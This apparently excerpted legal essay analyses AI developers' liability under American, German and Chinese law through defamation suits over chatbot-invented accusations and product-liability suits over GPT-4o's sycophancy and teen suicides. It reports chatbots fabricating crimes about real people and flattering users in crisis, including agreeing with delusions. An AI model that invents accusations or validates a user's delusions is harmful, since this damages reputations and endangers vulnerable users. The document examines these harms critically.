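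The federal government has separately demanded neutrality as a buyer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

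The order gives vendors no immunity in return. It also uses "neutrality" in a different sense from the telephone statutes. Those statutes govern how a company treats its customers, whereas the order regulates what the model writes and leaves the developer free to choose its customers. The government has more freedom to set conditions on what it buys than Florida and Texas had to regulate private platforms, but Yoo warns that it cannot make a benefit depend on giving up free speech, which may limit even that freedom.

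Members of Congress have not settled on either approach. Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft would repeal Section 230 and, according to Alston & Bird, differs from the White House's position on developers' liability. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

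The Senate draft would give developers uniform national rules like those Western Union obtained after 1910. But its duty of care would make them less like conduits, since a company with no control over content has little to be careful about.

### The parts of the business that do look like carriage

Volokh's method of judging a platform one function at a time works well for developers, because some of them do more than train models. Google also rents out computing power. A customer who trains a model on rented machines chooses the data, writes the code and keeps the result. Google supplies processors and electricity, as a telephone company supplies a line, and has no part in what the customer's model later generates. This is the strongest case for treating a developer as a conduit. A duty to serve all lawful customers would also make sense here, because the service is the same whatever the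 customer does with it. The law doesn't currently impose such a duty, and cloud companies set their own terms of use.

Henderson and colleagues think a company that hosts other developers' models probably has Section 230 immunity, while the creator of the model may not. Their example is HuggingFace Chat, which in 2023 offered only models that others had made. Carson's argument leads to the same result, because if a model's output is the speech of the company that trained it, a different company that merely runs the model is passing on another's information. Carson also accepts that a platform may keep its immunity when it hosts posts that users wrote with AI tools.

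A host can stop being a conduit if it fine-tunes the model or writes a system prompt that steers the model's answers. It then becomes partly responsible for those answers, as Roommates.com did by asking compulsory questions. Most deployers write such prompts, so a bank with a help chat is rarely a pure conduit. A developer that stores a deployer's privately fine-tuned copy is in a mixed position, because the deployer supplied the additional data but the developer trained the base model.

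A developer that releases open weights seems unlike a carrier, because it transmits nothing after the download. Henderson and colleagues point out that Section 230 protects an "interactive computer service", which the statute defines as one that gives several users access to a server, so a model that runs entirely on someone's laptop may not qualify. They note that a trivial change, such as having the model check the time over the internet, would probably fix this. The developer would still have to show that somebody else had provided the content.

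## Is the developer a publisher of what its model says?

If no other person wrote a chatbot's false accusation, the company that built and runs the chatbot looks like the accusation's publisher. American courts have begun to consider this argument in defamation suits.

A defamation plaintiff has to prove that the statement was false and damaging, that the defendant communicated it to someone else, that the defendant was at fault and, in many cases, that harm followed. A chatbot's answer leaves much less evidence of these things than a newspaper libel, for which there is a printed page, a subscription list and an editor who can remember what happened.

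If a chatbot wrongly reports that the builder went to prison for fraud, the developer can deny that it stated a fact. OpenAI has suggested that its outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as fact, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. The chatbot may have given the answer to one customer, or only to the builder himself, and telling someone a falsehood about himself is not publication. The next person to ask may get a correct answer, so it is hard to find out how many people read the false one. Nobody at the company wrote or approved the sentence. And if the customer didn't believe it, the builder may have lost nothing.

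The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. A private person like the builder generally has to show at least carelessness. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to mean that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### The journalist who checked

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* without invoking Section 230. The case tested each of these elements on facts that favoured OpenAI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary that falsely described the lawsuit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights,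 of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation.

Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the story because he was on the foundation's board and Walters was one of its spokesmen. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Riehl knew his version of ChatGPT had a cut-off date earlier than the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

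The Georgia court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, on three separate grounds. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts", given ChatGPT's knowledge cut-off date, the repeated on-screen warnings and his own experience of ChatGPT giving made-up answers.

Second, Walters had not proved fault. He argued that it was careless to release a system that OpenAI knew would sometimes invent things. The court answered that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every mistake however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He also failed to rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading, so he could not show actual malice either.

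Third, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He couldn't recover punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

The court asked what a reasonable "publisher" would do but did not decide whether OpenAI was one. *The Listener's First Amendment* says the judge applied ordinary defamation law "as though the output were a publisher's speech".

The ruling on fault protects a developer only from liability for merely releasing a fallible model. A plaintiff could still name a precaution, such as checking any accusation of crime against a source before showing it, and call an expert to testify that competitors take that precaution. According to Eric Goldman's blog, this kind of inquiry is expensive, and OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard a court would judge it by. Smaller developers might fail a standard that OpenAI meets automatically.

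The ruling on meaning will probably hold up less well over time. OpenAI called the answer obviously erroneous in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). That defence weakens as models improve, because users check less and the remaining errors are harder to spot. Inforrm (2026), a media law blog, similarly doubts that courts will give disclaimers the same weight once people rely on AI for everyday decisions. It also argues that Walters would have struggled in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, because the only person who read the claim did not believe it.

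### Twenty-two outputs after two letters

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who later filed a complaint against Google, learned in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He warned the company in a post on X that tagged its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini system that month.

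Starbuck then sent two letters, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which Google's legal department received. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs that he dates to after the second letter, between August 14 and October 17. They included claims that he raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and shot a man in the leg. Four placed him at the January 6, 2021, riot at the U.S. Capitol. He says the sources Google's AI cited were also invented. Google has not argued that any of the 22 outputs was true.

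On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win.

Google first argued that Starbuck had not shown who read the outputs. He had pointed to his children and colleagues, to two people who had approached him about answers they got from Google's AI, and to an AI answer that gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly rely on the AI's count while arguing that its statements about him were false. Adams thought it at least possible that the system kept an accurate count.

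She also distinguished *Walters*. Delaware law does not require that a reader believed the statement, and the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. The Delaware court did not yet know which warnings Google had shown to which users, so disclaimers could not end the case.

The parties accepted for the time being that Starbuck was a public figure, which made actual malice an issue. When the defendant is an organisation, a plaintiff must eventually show that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Neither side had given the court the two letters. Adams reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false claims, and might have reached people who police the AI's output and chose to do nothing. Google objected that its lawyers are not its engineers, but Adams was unwilling to assume that the legal department had no responsibility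 for policing output, since building and managing these systems is a team effort.

Starbuck also relied on an answer from Google's AI that described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, draws attention to this theory of proving malice, which Adams called sensational but would not reject before the parties had gathered evidence. The answer is poor evidence of malice because a language model has no special access to its developer's motives, and a user who presses it can easily get it to produce an admission, true or not. The letters are a better basis for the claim and would be just as strong without the AI's answer.

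The decision does not hold that a developer publishes what its model generates. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams analysed the case on that basis and took no position on whether such claims are ultimately viable.

### Wolf River's lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to lost business, which Walters could not. When its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, former customers said they had read in Google's search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. It sued Google in Ramsey County in March 2025, and says that none of the pages Google's AI Overview cited contained the claim. One customer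 walked away from a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive had told him the story was false.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes Wolf River's libel suit against Google as considerably stronger than earlier cases, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. Wolf River would then need to prove only carelessness. Its estimate of those losses has grown quickly, from $24.7 million for 2024 to between $110 million and $210 million.

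Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge, Jeffrey Bryan, sent it back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. He did not address the defamation question, so the strongest of the three claims is the only one in which no judge has yet commented on liability.

| | Walters | Starbuck | Wolf River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the false claim | One journalist, who soon disproved it | Two people he met, his children and colleagues, and possibly millions of users | Customers, some of whom cancelled |
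| Fault he or it must prove | Carelessness at least; the court found neither that nor malice | Malice | Probably carelessness |
| Harm | None, as he conceded | Emotional distress, including fear of attack | Lost contracts |
| Result | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Returned to state court, January 2026 |

### The sentence nobody knew

Fault is the awkward element in all three cases. Defamation law developed around people who knew what they were publishing. To decide whether a reporter acted with malice, a court asks what she believed about a sentence when she wrote it. When a model generates a sentence, no employee of the developer has any belief about it.

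So a public figure can hardly ever prove malice the first time a model invents an accusation, because knowing that a model makes mistakes is not the same as knowing that a particular statement is false. A plaintiff might answer that a newspaper would be reckless if it printed everything sent in by someone known to make things up, even if its editors never read the copy. That comparison has some force against a developer that makes no effort at accuracy, but little against one that can show, as OpenAI did, that it has spent heavily on reducing errors.

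A private plaintiff is better off, because carelessness can be found in the design of the system as well as in someone's attitude to a particular statement. She still has to say what the developer should have done. A court that accepts this kind of claim is judging the quality of a design, as courts do with manufacturers.

### Germany and China

German courts have avoided the problem of fault by using a remedy in the German civil code. A person whose rights are unlawfully interfered with can obtain an order requiring whoever causes the interference to stop, and the court doesn't have to find that the defendant was careless.

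On August 6, 2025, Grok's account on X named Campact, a German campaigning organisation, in a list of groups that it said depended heavily on state funding. Campact, which denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, obtained a temporary injunction from the Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025). The defendant was xAI, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*. The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. It thought that users would be especially likely to believe Grok's posts because Grok described them as fact-based, and that the operator had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account.

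The order is short, and the court issued it without a hearing. xAI had a chance to show that the claim was true but submitted nothing to support it. The reasoning also fits a chatbot that posts publicly under its own name better than one that answers a single user in private.

The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, LG München I (May 2026), is much more thorough. The judges noted that the overview opened by affirming the user's suspicion ("Ja"), arranged the material under its own headings and ended with advice on what to do. They treated these features, along with connections that none of the cited pages made, as signs that the text was Google's own, and added that only Google could influence the algorithm. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) stresses the further reason that victims would otherwise have no remedy, because they could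 not sue the websites, which had never made the claim.

Google argued that users know they should check AI summaries and can follow the links. The court replied that a chance to check a statement does not excuse it, just as a newspaper is responsible for a misleading front page even if the article inside is accurate. The overviews gave no indication that they might be unreliable. The Munich judges were much stricter on this point than the Georgia court, though Riehl, unlike the German readers, had seen explicit warnings. Google says it will appeal, according to the security association ASIS (2026).

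Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, gives providers the legal responsibility of producers of online content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the fault by measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. Illegal content in China includes a great deal of political speech, so the rule makes developers responsible to the state for their models' political output. Treating developers as publishers would make them answer for libel as newspapers do, but it can also help a state censor political speech.

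### Liability after notice

Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* suggests an answer for American law. Nobody at the company knows about a false statement when the model first makes it, but anyone can report it. If the builder writes to the developer, identifies the sentence and shows that he has never been to prison, someone at the company now knows the statement is false. A developer that then lets the model repeat the claim is in much the same position as a newspaper that reprints a story after learning that it is false. Even a public figure could prove actual malice on those facts.

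This is close to the rule for bookshops and for telegraph companies that had reason to know a customer was acting from spite. It also explains why Starbuck's two letters matter, and why their contents will matter more, because a letter that says only "your AI lies about me" doesn't give anyone enough information to fix the problem.

In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for the search terms it suggests to users, but generally only once it learned of a violation. The Munich judges considered whether that limit also applies to AI Overviews but found they didn't need to decide, because the publishers had notified Google. The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on February 2, 2026, with a copy by e-mail, and Google answered that it could not process complaints at that address. The lawyers then filled in Google's online form, and three weeks later Google asked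 for more information.

Wilkinson's objection in *Zeran*, that services would delete whatever anyone complained about, applies here too, but it is weaker when the model has invented the claim. AOL could not tell from a post whether the accusation in it was true. A developer can often tell whether an accusation has any source at all, and can suppress one that has none without deciding who is right. The Munich judges relied on this when they refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with the pages beneath it without contacting anyone. Wilkinson's objection applies fully when the model accurately summarises a real accusation that the accused person says is a lie. Liability on notice in those cases would probably make models useless for information about anyone who could have a lawyer send a complaint.

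### Can a developer stop one false claim?

Liability after notice assumes that a developer can act on the notice. A developer can't delete a false claim from a model the way a newspaper can delete a sentence from its website, because the claim exists only as a tendency, spread across the model's weights, to produce certain words after certain questions.

The developer can train the model on corrected examples to make the false claim less likely. This may work for the question the builder complained about but fail when someone asks in French, or asks which builders in town have criminal records. The developer can also filter finished answers for the claim, but the filter has to recognise every paraphrase without blocking an accurate report that the builder was falsely accused. If the claim would otherwise appear in 10,000 answers and the filter catches 99 percent of them, 100 people still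 read it. When the error comes from a search, the developer can stop the model from using the page that caused it. The crudest fix is to block all answers about the name, but this also blocks requests for the builder's telephone number and questions about other people with the same name, such as a candidate for office.

The Munich case shows that correction can change a model's output without ruling out a repeat of the original statements. Eight days after the lawyers' letter, the same search produced an overview with similar main points. Later overviews were different, and some included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google submitted these as proof that the problem was over. The court found that, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out the algorithms displaying the original statements again, and it granted the injunction with fines of up to €250,000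 for each breach.

Starbuck's allegations raise a different difficulty. The 22 outputs contain well over a dozen separate accusations, and a filter for accusations about the Capitol riot would have missed those about the shooting. If he is right, the model tended to attach crimes to his name. Blocking the sentences he had complained about would not have removed that tendency, so someone would have had to look for it.

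No court has received technical evidence on how often a corrected claim comes back, which makes it hard to say how demanding the rule should be. A duty to prevent a claim from ever recurring would be strict liability, and for many claims a developer could comply only by blocking the name. A duty to take reasonable steps within a reasonable time seems workable for a company that runs its own app or API, but it would do nothing about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

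### Is the output protected speech?

Publisher status also has advantages for a developer, because the First Amendment stops the government from telling a newspaper what to print. If a model's output is the developer's speech, or speech that users have a right to receive, the same protection could cover much of that output.

Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues for protection on two grounds. The Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, and he argues that this right holds whatever the information's source. He also argues that developers exercise editorial control, which *Moody* protects, when they choose training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. EFF adds that a chatbot's answer often reflects the user's own expression, since the user's instructions shaped it. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect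 Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many outputs are protected and that this should affect how judges handle the lawsuits.

The argument from editorial control applies well to a model's trained stance on abortion but poorly to an invented accusation, since nobody chose to accuse Walters of embezzlement. The Munich judges drew a similar distinction under German law. They held that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but that an algorithm had produced the statement, so it did not express any person's conviction. They saw the overviews mainly as a business activity and gave Google's interest in free expression little weight against the publishers' reputation.

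The right to receive information doesn't depend on finding a speaker, so it is the better argument against a state that forbids chatbots to discuss some subject. It is an odd defence in the injury suits, where the plaintiff is often the user, or the family of a user who has died, and the developer is relying on that user's right to hear the words that allegedly hurt him. A law can also target something narrower than ideas. Minnesota banned AI "nudification" in May 2026, and xAI did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. EFF accepts that governments may regulate chatbots if they fit the rules to the harm.

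Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words matters a great deal for injury claims, because a damages award under state law counts as a government restriction on speech. This is also why the malice rule binds every state. If the words are protected, a plaintiff who sues over them has to fit the claim into a recognised exception, such as defamation, which requires fault, or incitement, which covers only speech that the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and that is likely to do so. Very little that a model writes to a lonely teenager or a patient with chest pain would qualify as incitement, since no one at the company intended such a result. The lack of a culpable state of mind, which helps developers in defamation cases, would then help them in nearly every other case about words.

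Developers have begun to make this argument, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that a model's output is speech. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal. In another case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument to a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. She has reason to focus on conduct, because a claim about how OpenAI designed and ran its product has a better chance of avoiding the free-speech defence than one about what ChatGPT told the gunman.

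A developer can argue without contradiction that its model's output is protected speech and that no reasonable reader would take a particular answer as fact, since both are true of a novel. But the more a company insists that training and guardrails are its editorial judgment, the harder it becomes to deny that anyone there was responsible for a defamatory sentence. Platforms had the same problem after *Moody*, when plaintiffs cited the ruling against them.

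## Is the model a product and its developer a manufacturer?

Product liability is based on the thing that caused an injury, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that an employee knew about a harmful sentence before the model produced it. That appeals to families who blame a chatbot for a death. But they first have to persuade a judge that the chatbot is a product, and American judges have generally refused to apply product liability to words.

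### A mushroom book and a flight chart

The best-known refusal to treat information as a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants after eating them. They sued Putnam, which had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and had not written or edited it. The court held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not. It feared that strict liability for ideas would deter authors and publishers from sharing them. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher had no duty to check its authors' facts.

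The readers had relied on cases about Jeppesen, a company that makes charts for pilots. In one, an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964. Jeppesen's chart showed two views of the approach that seemed to be drawn to the same scale, although one covered a much longer distance than the other. In another, Jeppesen had accurately charted the government's landing procedure for an airport in Alaska, but the procedure itself contained an error. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable anyway, because it had turned the government's text into its own graphic, which pilots depended on.

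The judges in *Winter* left these rulings on flight charts in place. They compared a flight chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. They added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

A chatbot can resemble either, depending on the use. If someone photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible, the chatbot is closer to an instrument. Its answer is only words, like the encyclopedia's, but it assesses the particular mushroom, whereas Putnam's readers had to match the mushroom to the description themselves. If the same person asks whether life is worth living, the answer looks much more like a book.

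### Flattering a man in crisis

If a judge accepts that the chatbot is a product, the plaintiff has to show a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, the three kinds of defect in the 1998 restatement.

Developers call a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them "sycophancy". Many of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern the sycophancy of GPT-4o, a model the company released in 2024. For example, a man who has barely slept for a week might tell a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded signals and that his pills stop him from hearing them. If the chatbot praises his perceptiveness and agrees about the pills, he could stop taking them and end up in hospital.

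A manufacturing defect is the hardest kind of defect to show. Every user of a given model gets the same weights, so there is no faulty unit to compare with the rest. The man could argue that OpenAI's published Model Spec is the blueprint and that it prohibits sycophancy, so OpenAI is strictly liable for each flattering answer that departs from it. This argument is probably wrong, because a blueprint specifies a product's parts, while the Model Spec only sets goals for training. Accepting it would also penalise OpenAI for publishing its goals.

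A design claim fits better, and under the 1998 test the man would have to name a reasonable alternative design. He could propose a different system prompt, training that rewards agreement less, or a filter that recognises signs of a crisis. Tech Justice Law, which represents many of the plaintiffs, filed the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) in June. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", which is some evidence for his claim.

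The admission is narrower than the complaint suggests. OpenAI made it in April 2025 about one update, which it withdrew within days. For someone hurt during those days, the version OpenAI restored is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. Someone hurt at another time would have to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was also too sycophantic and that OpenAI could have changed it at a reasonable cost.

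The drawbacks of a fix include harm to other users. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, and one in a thousand involves a user in crisis. A filter that spots 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would catch 9,000 real cases and interrupt 99,900 other people, so only about one interruption in twelve would be justified. If the filter only adds a line with a helpline number, a jury would probably consider the harm trivial. If it ends the conversation, it also cuts off novelists, nurses and people who want to talk about a friend's death, and the fix looks much worse.

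The burden of proof varies by state. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff has to show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. Shifting this burden to the company helps plaintiffs considerably, because the developer has the training records and test results.

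In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old, OpenAI argued that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. That is a good answer to a charge of carelessness but only a partial answer to a claim of defective design, because a company can test diligently and still sell a product that it could have made safer.

A warning claim would allege that OpenAI should have told the man that its chatbot tends to agree with people and is no substitute for a doctor. Warnings are easy to add, but one is unlikely to help a man who believes his neighbours are signalling to him. They make more sense for parents, who can act on them.

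### Garcia and the line between an app and its ideas

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, addresses these questions more fully than any other court decision. Sewell Setzer III was 14 in April 2023 when he began using Character A.I., an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He gave up basketball and spent more and more time alone in his room. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

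Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that its app was a service. In deciding that request, Conway had to assume that Garcia's account was true. Florida follows the 1965 rule on defective products, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them much as they do tangible property.

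Earlier judges had refused to treat video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books as products when plaintiffs blamed them for inspiring violence. But a Florida trial court had ruled in 2022 that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who said the app had distracted the driver. The complaint was about how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, let them report problems or let them exclude indecent material, and that its characters stuttered to convey nervousness, appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than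 ideas or expressions within the app". Ramakrishnan cites the order for the proposition that chatbots are products, which is more than Conway decided.

Her line works well for a missing age check but less well for flattery, which consists entirely of words. One way to apply it is to ask whether the developer could fix the problem without deciding which ideas the model may express. Sycophancy looks like a design choice on this test, because the developer could make the model less inclined to agree with users whatever the subject. A rule that the model must never discuss suicide would restrict a topic, so a claim that depended on such a rule would be much closer to *Winter*. A developer would probably reply that a supportive tone is itself part of what it wants to express.

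Conway's reasoning also has a weak point. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but in a sense everything a model writes is possible only because of its training. If that were enough to treat a conversation as the result of a product defect, her exception for ideas would protect nothing.

Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' free speech rights, much as a beer seller was once allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. The company compared its characters to those in video games, but Conway asked how they were alike. Citing Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody*, she declined "at this stage" to treat the output as speech. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

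The case settled in January 2026, so no jury compared alternative designs and no appeal court reviewed the distinction between app and ideas. Other judges are therefore free to draw it differently.

### Google as a maker of parts

Garcia also sued Google as the maker of a component, a claim that matters to any developer whose model runs inside someone else's app. Under the Florida rule, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

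Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. According to the complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in November 2021 to start their own company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024 it agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the company's model and hired the founders back.

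Conway said it would not be enough if the start-up had merely used technology like LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property to it, and Conway found this sufficient. For Google's part in the integration, she relied on Garcia's allegation that the product could not have existed without Google's cloud services. She contrasted Google's role with that of a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Another court had found that the seat company was not involved enough in the finished car.

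The claim about the model is much stronger than the one about the cloud, because a tendency to flatter users can come from a model but not from the processors that run it. If supplying processors made Google a manufacturer, every company that rents out computing power would be one too, though Conway narrowed that result by distinguishing services tailored to one customer from those open to the general public. Google's spokesperson told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that Google did not design the app "or any component part of it". Because the case settled, no court will test that statement in it.

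A foundation model is the most important component of any chatbot built on it. If a bank's help chat gives dangerous answers because the model behaves that way in every deployment, the component rule favours holding the developer liable. If the bank's system prompt is the cause, the developer has a good defence unless its engineers helped write the prompt.

### The cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 suits filed against OpenAI across California, so that one trial judge could manage them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of the cases in their motion, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five deaths among those eight, of people aged 16 to 48. The defects alleged in the motion include a memory that stores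 intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a push to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability that can displace human relationships.

Sycophancy is more convincing as a defect than memory or availability, because it is much less useful. Memory and availability are useful to almost everybody, and a safer alternative would have to keep most of that usefulness.

OpenAI supported coordination, while the father in the *Raine* case and a bank suing as the executor of a woman's estate opposed it. The order also stopped further argument over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until the state assigned a trial judge, which postponed the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. The name of the proceeding doesn't settle that question, since the lawyers' own motion had called the proceeding the "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation".

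The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. His estate has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also handled *Bouck*, ruled that an existing state case was no reason to throw out that federal suit. The ruling concerned the overlap between lawsuits. The two estates' suits raise the question of what OpenAI owed to a user and to someone the user harmed.

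Plaintiffs filed four more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco on October 14, and their lawyers expect these to join the coordinated proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

On the same day, eight state attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued OpenAI separately. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Texas sued under its consumer protection laws later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Florida had already sued in June, and in September a federal judge sent its consumer protection case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

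These suits largely avoid the product question. A state that proves OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT's safety doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, or that a better design existed. The complaints cite sycophancy, but as evidence that the company was manipulating users to keep them engaged.

In three other suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one. The suits are in a Florida federal court and concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises the company's motion to dismiss them, which also argues that OpenAI isn't liable for a criminal's misuse of facts its chatbot gave him. In an earlier motion, which Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers, OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

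The judge had not ruled on the product argument when Law360 reported it in October 2026. Florida law applies, as it did in *Garcia*, and Conway's order is persuasive but not binding. OpenAI has a better argument here than Character Technologies had. If ChatGPT only told the gunman facts that he could have found in a library, the complaint is about information, and *Winter* clearly favors OpenAI. If the plaintiffs can show that he revealed his intentions and ChatGPT kept helping, the complaint is about a system that failed to react, which is much closer to a defect in the app.

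### Bills and a directive that answer the question in advance

Legislators can declare that AI is a product. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would do this nationwide. It covers nearly all AI, including systems far simpler than a foundation model. A person could sue a developer for careless design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the system, or for selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

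The bill defines "design" very broadly, to include the choice of training data, the testing and fine-tuning, and even "unexpected skills or behaviors". That would defeat the argument that nobody designed a model's behavior because it emerged in training. But the bill requires a plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design when she alleges negligence, and does not clearly apply the same requirement to strict liability. If it doesn't apply there, few plaintiffs would bother to allege negligence.

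The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025, the day it was introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

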